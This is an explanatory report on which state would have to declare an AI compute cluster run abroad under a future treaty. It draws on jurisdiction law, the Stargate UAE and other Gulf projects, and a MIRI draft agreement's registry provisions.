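# Which State Must Declare an AI Compute Cluster Built Abroad: Territorial and Nationality Jurisdiction

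## What does it mean to declare a cluster, and when does a state have jurisdiction over it?

An AI compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task, such as training a large model. Some proposals for an international treaty on AI would require its parties (the states that join it) to declare their large clusters by formally notifying an international body of each one. As of October 2026, no such treaty is in force. The proposals raise an old legal problem because companies often run clusters in other countries. The host state is the country where the cluster is located, and the home state is the country whose nationality the operating company or its parent holds.

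Suppose a company incorporated in state A sets up a subsidiary, which is a separate company, under the law of state B. The subsidiary runs a cluster in B with a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip.) The chips came from A, under A's export rules. A and B have both joined a treaty that requires each party to declare "its" large clusters. Each government can make a fair case that this cluster belongs to the other.

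### Two layers of duty

A treaty binds states, so it can reach the company in the example only through a government. The duty to declare therefore has two layers. Under national law, a government orders companies to tell a ministry where their clusters are, how large they are, and who runs them. Under international law, the government then declares those clusters to the treaty body. A state can collect company reports without any treaty. It can also owe a declaration about a cluster whose operator it has no legal means of questioning, and then it must either break the treaty or piece the declaration together from customs records and satellite images.

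The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists reasons to declare chips and buildings even though the worry is about what AI models can do. The brief gives the views of independent scientists, not the UN's. Developers need compute, and the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and hard to hide. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Inspectors can measure compute in operations per second or in memory. Only a few firms are important to the supply of compute, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. By contrast, even a model's developers cannot yet reliably verify its inner workings to outsiders.

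The same brief describes a reporting scheme that computer scientists are discussing. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify "their host government or a designated international body", and the firm supplying the compute would check for that notification before giving the developer access to the cluster. The scheme covers training runs rather than facilities, but it has the same difficulty, because "host government" could mean either state when a developer from A trains in B. The scientists also point out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that rely on the location of chips or on tracing their shipment. A rule that leaves clusters abroad undeclared would encourage developers to do this.

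A declaration also has a drawback, since it consists largely of basic facts, such as location and capacity, that can reveal strategically sensitive information. The choice of which state files it therefore also determines which government decides how much to disclose.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over persons, things and events. A state may claim it on the basis of territory or nationality. Territorial jurisdiction covers everyone and everything on the state's soil, including foreigners. Nationality jurisdiction covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. In the example, B has territorial jurisdiction over the building, chips, staff and subsidiary, and A has nationality jurisdiction over the parent company.

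Jurisdiction, whatever its basis, has two parts that follow different rules. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules for conduct, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance with them. Cedric Ryngaert's handbook chapter *International jurisdiction law* counts inspecting facilities as enforcement, along with making arrests and seizing evidence. Ordering someone to declare a cluster is therefore an exercise of prescriptive jurisdiction, while visiting the cluster to verify the declaration is an exercise of enforcement jurisdiction.

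Lawyers still start from the *Lotus* case on jurisdiction, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court at The Hague. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court.

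France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it had jurisdiction as long as no rule prohibited it. The Court agreed with Turkey, but held that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a custom or treaty permits it. When a state makes rules or holds trials at home about events abroad, however, the Court held that it has "a wide measure of discretion", subject only to specific prohibitions. The Court found none that barred the prosecution of Demons.

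*Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, describes enforcement jurisdiction as still strictly territorial. This is the firmest rule that applies to the cluster. A's officials cannot enter the data hall in B, seize a server or count the racks unless B agrees or has already agreed by treaty, even though the parent is A's own company and the chips left A under licence. The law is less settled when no official crosses a border. Western governments increasingly order companies within their reach to hand over data stored on servers abroad, and Ryngaert considers it unclear whether international law allows this. An order from A requiring the parent to report what it knows about the cluster is a milder version of those demands, since the parent may well hold the facts in its own offices in A.

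The Court's permissive view of rule-making has held up less well. Ryngaert finds that it does not fully match what states do, since they tend to act as if they needed a recognised ground, the approach a Harvard research project set out in 1935. He counts five main grounds today: territory, nationality, the nationality of the victim (which the Harvard draft left out), the state's own security, and universality, which requires no link but covers only a few grave crimes. American jurists have since put the general idea into a single test in the fourth edition of their restatement of US foreign relations law (2018). A state may make rules for a matter if there is a "genuine connection" between the two. Opinio Juris presents this as a change in custom since the *Lotus* rather than a refinement of it. Ryngaert agrees that the test reflects current law, but he notes that international law does not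 define it further and that states have seldom invoked it to contest another state's claim.

The disagreement matters little for A and B, because each has one of the least disputed kinds of connection to the cluster and so may make rules about it on either view. It does matter for a third state, such as one whose citizens own shares in the parent company or whose firms rent time on the cluster. On the 1927 view, that state could demand reports about the cluster unless a rule forbade it. On the modern view, it would first have to show a genuine connection, and a few shareholders would probably not be enough.

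Jurisdiction based on effects is a harder case. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the predecessor of the 2018 text, recognises jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect inside a state's territory. A model trained in B may have users in every country, so on a loose reading nearly every government could claim jurisdiction over the cluster. Ryngaert doubts that an effect alone is a sufficient connection, at least in criminal law. Even if it were, it would not help identify which state must declare the cluster, because nearly every state could claim jurisdiction on that ground.

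A treaty has to settle which state must declare the cluster, because the general rules of jurisdiction do not. The grounds of jurisdiction have no formal ranking, so territory does not automatically take priority over nationality, and A and B can both lawfully regulate the same cluster. Jurisdiction also carries no duty to use it, so general international law lets A and B each require reports from the companies within its jurisdiction but does not oblige either state to do so or to share the reports with anyone else.

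### Which state a company belongs to

Nationality jurisdiction over a company requires the company to have a nationality, and the usual authority on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The facts resemble the cluster example, with power stations instead of chips. Barcelona Traction was a holding company, incorporated in Toronto in 1911, that built up an electricity business in Catalonia through subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the rest Spanish. By the outbreak of the Spanish Civil War, the group supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. In 1948 a Spanish court declared the holding company bankrupt, and a new Spanish company eventually took over the business. Belgium sued Spain on the ground that Belgians owned most of the shares, as much as 88% by Belgium's account.

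The Court rejected Belgium's claim because a company has rights separate from those of its owners, and only its national state can bring a claim for a wrong done to it. Under the traditional rule, that is the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office. Here it was Canada, which had protested for some years and then stopped. The Court recognized that some governments also require, for example, management in their territory or substantial ownership by their nationals before they protect a company, but it found that no such test had won general acceptance. It also reasoned that if ownership counted, a holder of 1% of the shares would have as good a claim to protection as a holder of 90%. Because shares in international companies are widely scattered and change hands often, competing claims by governments would then create "confusion and insecurity"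 in economic relations.

Under that test, the subsidiary in the example is a national of B, even if the parent in A owns every share, appoints every director and wrote the software that schedules every job. B then has both territorial and nationality jurisdiction over the operator. A has nationality jurisdiction over the parent but, on the orthodox view, not over anyone in B.

If the company from A had instead opened a branch in B, the operator of the cluster would be A's own national acting abroad, because a branch is part of the company and has no separate legal personality. A could then regulate the operator directly. B would keep its territorial jurisdiction but lose jurisdiction based on the operator's nationality. The equipment, staff and electricity use would be the same as with a subsidiary, and only the company's legal form in B would differ. A treaty that required each party to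 declare clusters "operated by its companies" would therefore put the duty on A for a branch and on B for a subsidiary, so a company could choose its legal form according to which government it preferred.

The *Barcelona Traction* rule is weaker than this makes it look. The judgment is about diplomatic protection, that is, which state may complain when another state mistreats a company. It does not settle which state may regulate a company, let alone which must declare its facilities, so applying it to a cluster registry is an inference by analogy. The Court also accepted that national laws sometimes "lift the corporate veil", looking through a company to the people behind it, for instance to stop fraud or the evasion of legal obligations, and that international law may do the same in special circumstances. Those circumstances might include a parent creating a subsidiary in B only to escape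 A's reporting law. Ryngaert describes a related ground, anti-evasion, on which some regulators already apply their rules to artificial arrangements abroad, though he would not let them use it against genuine business between foreigners.

Some states routinely go further. The United States applies parts of its sanctions law to foreign companies that Americans control, including foreign subsidiaries. Other governments have objected, as the European Community did in 1982 over a similar extension of US export rules, but Ryngaert records that the United States has not given up the practice. Governments object much less to duties placed on the parent itself. Several European states require companies incorporated at home to watch for human-rights and environmental risks throughout their supply chains abroad, and other governments have generally not protested. A is therefore on safer ground ordering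 the parent to report on its subsidiary's cluster than ordering the subsidiary to report.

### "Jurisdiction or control"

Because "territory" can be too narrow a term, many treaties extend a state's duty to places or activities under its "jurisdiction or control". The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this phrase, as do several environmental instruments. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, explains the phrase carefully in its draft articles, *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles oblige states to guard against serious physical damage across borders. They do not deal with declarations, so their definitions are only a guide here.

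In the Commission's commentary, "jurisdiction" covers everything on a state's territory and any activity elsewhere over which international law authorises the state to act, such as what happens on a ship that flies its flag. "Control" applies where a state governs a place in fact without any legal right to do so, and the Commission's examples are intervention, occupation and unlawful annexation. The commentary refers to South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, which the International Court of Justice had held illegal. South Africa still had the duties of a government there, even though it had no right to govern.

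In the treaty phrase, "control" means control by a state, so the cluster is not under A's control just because a parent company in A controls it. The parent's staff may hold the passwords and could switch the machines off from A, but A's government administers nothing in B. It has no police there, and if the subsidiary breaks a safety rule, B's courts hear the case. If corporate control counted as state control, every foreign-owned factory would be under the control of its owner's government. The answer could change if A's own ministry or armed forces ran the cluster on a base in B, or if A occupied the area.

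The word "jurisdiction" offers the better argument for reaching A. International law allows A to regulate its parent company's conduct abroad, so the running of the cluster arguably falls indirectly under A's jurisdiction. But the Commission states that, for its articles, territorial jurisdiction prevails where jurisdictions compete, which would place the duty on B alone. A few paragraphs later, the commentary states that where several states have concurrent jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply, and they must act jointly when appropriate. The two statements are consistent if "competing" means claims that cannot both stand and "concurrent" means claims that can. Two declarations of one cluster can both stand, since nothing B files prevents A from filing too. That favours a duty on both, provided that A's authority over a parent company counts as jurisdiction over what its subsidiary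 does. The Commission did not consider that case, and it disclaimed any attempt to resolve every conflict of jurisdiction.

### The four possible answers

Which state must declare the 100,000 H100-equivalents in B depends on how the treaty assigns the duty. If the duty follows territory, the host state, B, declares the cluster, and A need do nothing even though its company built it. If the duty follows the company, the home state, A, declares it, but the treaty must expressly name the parent company, because the subsidiary is incorporated in B and therefore has B's nationality.

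The host state and the home state of the company that built the cluster both declare it if the treaty names both territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction, or if it uses "jurisdiction or control" and the parties read that phrase broadly. The treaty body then receives two declarations of the same cluster, and unless it matches them, its register will count 100,000 H100-equivalents as 200,000.

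If B, where the cluster is located, has not joined the treaty, neither state declares the cluster when the duty falls on the host state. The same is true when the duty follows the operator's nationality, because the subsidiary is a B company. Even if both states have joined, the cluster can go undeclared when A reads an unclear clause as assigning the duty to the host state and B reads it as assigning the duty to the parent company's state.

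## Who owns, runs and hosts the US-built clusters in the Gulf?

Stargate UAE, now under construction in Abu Dhabi, is the largest cluster that American companies are due to run in the Gulf. An Emirati company is putting up the buildings and probably owns the chips, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, are to run the machines. This arrangement does not quite match the example of a parent in A with a subsidiary in B. "US-built" also describes the cluster only loosely, because the technology and operators are American but the builder is Emirati.

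### Stargate UAE and the campus around it

The US Department of Commerce announced the UAE–US AI Campus, a plan for 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres in Abu Dhabi, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) during President Trump's visit that May. News reports often confuse the campus with its first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. Only the first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE are due to be finished soon.

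A week after the visit, the partners announced that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Cisco would supply network security and connections (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). The UAE president's office lists the same roles in *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) identifies the developer as Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company.

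The partners' description leaves open who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, but it also notes that reported export agreements would let "G42 and/or Oracle" acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If Oracle buys them, an American company owns the computing equipment in an Emirati building. If G42 buys them, the host state's own company owns everything on the site, and the American companies contribute only their expertise and their business as customers.

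G42 is also close to the Emirati government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. Because of these ties, the UAE would probably have little trouble learning how many chips G42 holds, though the ties do not make G42 an organ of the state.

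*Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as the first in an OpenAI programme that helps governments build "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with the US government. Both the UAE and the US can cite that description to support their claims over the cluster. The cluster will also have a mix of users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects it to have the capacity, once finished, to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

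Gulf investors may also take a stake in OpenAI itself. The company signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies in November 2026, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Under the *Barcelona Traction* test, such a stake would not change OpenAI's nationality.

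### How much computing 200 megawatts is

Companies announce data centres in megawatts, but a treaty threshold would probably count computing capacity. Converting one to the other takes an assumption about how much power each unit of computing needs, and Epoch AI's projections supply one. It expects the first two buildings to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents on 200 MW of IT power, meaning power for the computers alone. That comes to about 790 watts for each H100-equivalent:

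200,000,000 W ÷ 253,000 ≈ 790 W

Epoch AI expects the full 1 GW in January 2028 and projects that it will provide 2,021,000 H100-equivalents, at about 495 watts each. Power per H100-equivalent falls because newer chips do more work per watt. At the 2028 average, the first two buildings would have about 404,000 H100-equivalents, 60% more than Epoch AI estimates. If a state declared only "200 MW", the treaty body would not know where in that range the true number fell.

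The word "capacity" is also ambiguous. Cooling and other overhead raise a site's total power 20–50% above its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. Epoch AI reads the 200 MW as IT power. If G42 meant total site power, only about 133 to 167 MW would reach the computers, and at 790 watts per H100-equivalent the first phase would hold 169,000 to 211,000 of them.

Even the low figure exceeds the 100,000 in the earlier example, so the dispute over who must declare the cluster would not concern a marginal case. The full cluster would be larger than any now running. The biggest on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

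Epoch AI's entry for Stargate UAE, updated on 23 November 2026, lists none of the site's capacity as running. That figure is based on a projected opening date of 1 December, because Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site was a year old by then. An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work "never stopped" during the Iran war, and the newspaper's article, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, described the first phase as almost finished.

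### The other four gigawatts

Everything beyond the first phase "remains on paper", according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At the density Epoch AI projects for 2028, the planned 5 GW would hold about 10 million H100-equivalents. That is half of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

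After Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states in 2026, Emirati officials started to consider a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus, according to four of the people who spoke to Reuters. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. The first phase is expected to stay where it is.

Dispersal would matter for a registry with a size threshold. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. Under a treaty about clusters, the network would matter instead. Five sites in five emirates might count as five small clusters, or as one if fast links let them train a model together. The count would also depend on whether the register was organised by owner or by operator.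 If G42 owned all the chips on a campus and rented them to four American companies, the register would list one very large holding by owner, or four smaller ones by operator.

The governments have named the intended operators only in general terms. The campus will house "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other big enterprises, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Embassy hopes they will reach nearly half of the world's population from there. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* describes G42 as the builder and several US companies as its partners in running the site. In October 2025 Semafor reported advanced talks between G42 and Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, among others. Until such talks produce contracts, no one can assign those 4 GW to a home state.

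### Microsoft, Amazon and Saudi Arabia

Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE reverses the probable chip ownership at Stargate. In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced 200 MW of additional data-centre capacity, which Khazna, an Emirati company, would provide. The US licences for the chips went to Microsoft, so Khazna owns the building and Microsoft owns and runs the equipment inside. If chip ownership determined which state must declare a cluster, the United States would declare Microsoft's and the UAE would probably declare OpenAI's, although both companies would be tenants of the same developer.

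An attack could make a state's declaration out of date after it is filed. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Reuters reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. These are general cloud centres, and Reuters gave no figure for the AI chips in them. If they held a declarable cluster, Amazon's engineers would know within hours how much of it still worked, while the host government would know that the building had been hit but would need Amazon to tell it what remained.

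Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain buys chips from American makers and has announced data centres with American partners. The clearest case for a declaration rule is a 500 MW site that Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced in November 2025. Saudi Arabia is clearly the host state, but the home state will be unclear until the two companies settle who will own the chips and who will control the machines day to day.

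The table lists the states that might have to declare the clusters. "By chips" means the treaty follows the nationality of the chip owner, and "by operator" means it follows the nationality of the company running the cluster. The table is based on the assumption that the American groups operate directly or through branches.

| Project | Status in late 2026 | Host state | Building and chips | Operator or main user | Candidates for home state |
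|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW planned; first 200 MW due around the end of 2026 | UAE | G42 owns the buildings and probably the chips | OpenAI and Oracle operate; OpenAI is the main user | UAE by chips; United States by operator |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | 4 GW announced; layout under review | UAE | G42 builds; chip ownership open | American cloud companies expected | Depends on the contracts |
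| Microsoft capacity from Khazna | 200 MW announced in 2025 | UAE | Khazna provides the buildings; Microsoft owns the chips | Microsoft | United States |
| Amazon Web Services centres | Running before the war; damaged in March 2026 | UAE and Bahrain | Amazon presumably owns the servers | Amazon | United States |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW announced in 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Chip ownership open | xAI, with Humain as partner | Saudi Arabia or United States |

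Every row has an entry in the host column, but several have none in the home column. The table assumes that OpenAI and Oracle operate through branches. If they used Abu Dhabi subsidiaries instead, the United States would no longer appear in the Stargate UAE row unless the treaty named the parent company.

Satellite pictures show where a data centre stands and how many cooling units sit on its roof, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that its owner and user may be unclear. A treaty body could therefore use such pictures to check whether a host state had left a cluster off its list. It would need the contracts to check a home state's list.

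The UAE can also measure the campus's electricity use. Zanon reports that the full campus could consume as much electricity as a quarter of current Emirati demand, a load too large for the government to miss. Without asking OpenAI, the UAE could estimate the cluster's capacity from its power use, within the margins worked out above, but it could not tell from that what OpenAI was training.

The United States may also host Emirati-run clusters. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, G42 will lead a consortium to build and invest in AI infrastructure in other countries, including the United States, and the UAE has agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. If G42 operated a cluster in Texas, the United States would be the host state and the UAE a candidate for home state. American negotiators who wanted the home state to declare Stargate UAE would then have to accept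 the UAE declaring the Texas cluster.

### How common the split is

Countries well beyond the Gulf also host data centres run by foreign companies. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins recorded which countries had advanced AI chips in the public cloud regions of the largest providers. Some countries hosted chips suited to training models, others hosted chips better suited to running finished ones, and many hosted none. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the same researchers examined separately where the data centres stand, which country's companies provide the service, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can have many data centres and still depend on foreign companies for both the service and the chips.

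The UAE only partly fits that description. American firms supply its chips and will run its largest cluster, but an Emirati company probably owns the hardware. The method is also limited as a basis for a registry because it covers only computing that cloud companies offer to the public. It could miss an enormous cluster that serves mainly one developer, as Stargate UAE is meant to.

### What the governments have agreed

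The United States and the UAE announced the campus together with a government-to-government framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to Reuters, the main terms were that the UAE got access to Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The deal Reuters describes does not require either country to report clusters to the other or to anyone else.

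Relations have since grown closer. A joint working group on AI met for the first time in April 2026, The National reported. In July the United States moved the UAE into group A:5 of its export rules, a category for close partners. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the move as recognition that the UAE is among America's most trusted technology partners. American export licences can carry reporting conditions, but these require the companies holding the licences to report to the US government, not to an international body.

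On 15 November 2026, Qatar and the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, along with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, which the UAE joined early in 2026. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain were not among the first signatories, so the declaration covers only some of the Gulf sites in the table.

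The full text, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no duty to report or declare a cluster. Its operative part sets out a "common understanding" of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure worth protecting. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the physical and digital systems that support those chains, among them energy and communications networks. The signatories affirm that safeguarding both is "a shared endeavor". The text has no clause on ratification, inspection or breach, and reads as a political statement rather than a treaty.

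An AI cluster probably falls within those definitions, since it contains sensitive chips and depends on critical infrastructure, but that does not settle who must declare it. The declaration refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to apply its own rules under its own jurisdiction. It also leans towards secrecy, since it lists the unauthorised exposure of data among the harms to prevent, whereas declaring a cluster to an international body deliberately discloses some facts.

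The UAE has an immediate reason to share that concern. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map purporting to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A declaration giving the cluster's coordinates would therefore bear on the security of both states, although being near the base does not put the cluster under American control as the International Law Commission defines it.

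The signatories could still take up reporting later. They resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed groups deals with the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the declaration's term for AI and the one the US government currently uses. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the following six months. A common list of large clusters would fit the security group's subject, but the governments have not announced one. If the ten aligned states kept such a list among themselves, the treaty body would still have no declaration from either Washington or Abu Dhabi.

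## What do draft AI treaties say about clusters abroad?

Governments have not agreed on a common register of clusters, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. A detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The agreement, run by a coalition led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

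Scher and colleagues write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They offer their draft as an illustration and describe its numbers as best guesses. An ambiguous phrase in the draft is therefore more likely to be an oversight than a compromise between negotiators, and deserves less weight than the same phrase in a signed treaty.

### What the MIRI draft would register

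The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, make a covered cluster, but two do not because they reach exactly 16.

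The threshold is low because the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and put runs above 10^22 FLOP under supervision. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The running example's cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, operated in state B by a subsidiary of a company from state A, would reach 10^24 in under three hours. The first phase of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates at 253,000 H100-equivalents, would be nearly 16,000 times the threshold.

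Such a low threshold would also make disputes over clusters abroad common. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to decide which state must declare even three AI servers in a company's foreign office, whereas under a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents the question would arise for only a few giant sites.

The definition does not depend on ownership, so chips that several tenants rent in one hall form a single covered cluster. Fast links could also join a hall in state A and a hall in state B into one cluster, and the draft has no rule for dividing such a cluster between the two states' registers.

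Each party would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate its covered clusters, move them into facilities it has declared, and submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's treaty organisation. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each party would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place and in private ownership as long as they were monitored.

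An appendix to the draft sets a slower timetable, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline. Authorities would deal with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding the smallest could take two years. The conflict does not affect the cluster in B, which would be among the first on any list.

The register does not record the owner, the operator or the main user. If A and B both declared the cluster in B, the Technical Body could match the two filings by serial number, but it could not tell from B's filing alone that a company from A ran the machines.

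Parties would also give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve it. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving parties would coordinate with the Technical Body on routing, custody and receipt. These terms suit a shipment better than a sale that leaves the chips in place. Suppose G42 sold the chips in the Stargate UAE hall to Oracle without moving them. If the duty to declare followed the owner's nationality, it would pass from the UAE to the United States. Possibly no one would have to notify the Technical Body, because the draft does not define "transfer".

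### Which state would have to register the cluster in B

Two phrases in Article V of the draft could determine which state must declare a cluster built abroad. The first paragraph requires each party to ensure that covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. The fifth paragraph requires each party to submit a register of "their" clusters. The draft doesn't define either phrase, and neither paragraph mentions clusters that a party's company runs abroad.

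If "jurisdiction" means territory, and "their" clusters are simply the ones that the first paragraph covers, B declares the cluster and A files nothing.

If "their" clusters means those of a party's companies, B still declares the subsidiary's cluster. If A's company had opened a branch instead, A would list the chips in its register and B would declare the hall, because the hall would still be within B's jurisdiction and B would have to ensure that it was a declared facility.

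Both states would have to register the cluster if "jurisdiction" had its full legal meaning, which includes nationality jurisdiction, and if A's authority over the parent company extended to the subsidiary's cluster. Article I gives this reading some support because it obliges each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A lawyer could argue that "jurisdictions" must cover something that "borders" does not, and clusters that a party's companies run abroad are an obvious candidate.

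It is much harder to make the home state, A, the only state with a duty to declare. The cluster is in B, so B has jurisdiction over it in any ordinary sense of the word. A treaty would need to exclude B expressly to place the duty on A alone.

"Their" could also mean clusters that the government owns, in which case neither A nor B would declare a private company's cluster. That reading would leave most large AI data centres off the register and make little sense alongside the provisions that let private owners keep their chips.

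Most of the evidence in the draft suggests that the host state must declare the cluster. Scher and colleagues generally use "jurisdiction" to mean a place. Article I refers to "non-Party states and jurisdictions", which probably covers places such as Taiwan, whose position the draft discusses at length. The appendix on finding chips has each country search for clusters "within their borders", and Article V calls the search a "domestic" process. The table lists the provisions most relevant to the example.

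| Provision | Duty | Wording that sets its reach | State with the duty in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article I | Prevent the development of superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | B; also A if "jurisdictions" adds to "borders" |
| Article IV | Report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | B for the subsidiary's runs; A for the parent's |
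| Article V, paragraph 1 | Keep clusters in declared facilities | "within their jurisdiction" | B; also A on a broad reading |
| Article V, paragraph 5 | Submit and update a register | "their" clusters | B; also A on a broad reading |
| Article X | Admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours | The nation where the site is | B |
| Article XV | Remove clusters or disable them after giving notice of withdrawal | "from its territory" | B |

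Article IV is the main exception, because it puts the duty on whoever conducts a training run. If engineers at the parent company in A started a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the cluster in B, A would have to report the run, since the parent is within its jurisdiction, while B would register the cluster. A could supply the training code and data that the report must include more easily than B, because the parent probably holds them. But American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing at the training facility in B, so A could not complete the procedure without B's cooperation.

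Scher and colleagues considered activity that spans several countries when they drafted Article VIII, on restricted research. Their example is a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. To prevent gaps, the article lists separate acts that parties must not commit, including funding, hosting, supervising and providing chips, so that each state is responsible for the part that concerns it. Article V has no such list. If it listed hosting, owning and operating a cluster, state B would have a duty as host and state A would have one for its company. Article V also doesn't use the phrase "jurisdiction or control", although the commentary on Article X quotes a passage of the Chemical Weapons Convention that contains it.

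If A and B disagreed, either could ask the Executive Council to clarify the matter as an "ambiguous situation" under Article XI. The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. In a dispute over Stargate UAE, the United States could therefore veto any ruling on its own duty to declare the cluster, and the UAE would have no vote.

The two council members would also receive every register in full, since the Technical Body may not withhold information from either. If the UAE declared Stargate UAE, a filing that the United States had not prepared would give China the number, type and serial numbers of the chips that American companies operate there. China would also receive an American filing, but the United States would have compiled it.

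### Chips in states outside the agreement

Article VI is meant to keep new chips out of non-party states. Sales and transfers of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, while those to non-party states or to "entities outside a Party State" would have a presumption of denial. The presumption appears to depend on where the recipient is, regardless of who owns it. If B had not joined, the parent in A could therefore expect a refusal if it tried to send more chips to its wholly owned subsidiary in B.

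The wording is harder to apply to a branch. The company as a whole is in A, a party, and would be moving its own property to its own office, so one could argue that the chips had not gone to an entity outside a party state. That reading would defeat the clause's purpose, but the clause would have to refer to the chips' destination to rule it out.

Article VI restricts new sales and transfers, but the draft has no procedure for registering or recovering chips that were already in a non-party state such as B when the agreement took effect. If Article V follows territory, nobody has to declare those chips. If it also follows nationality, A must declare the cluster, put it under monitoring and make it accessible to inspectors. A could order the parent company to report what it knows, or perhaps to have the machines shut down, but it could not fully comply with Article V because it has no power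 to admit inspectors to a building in B.

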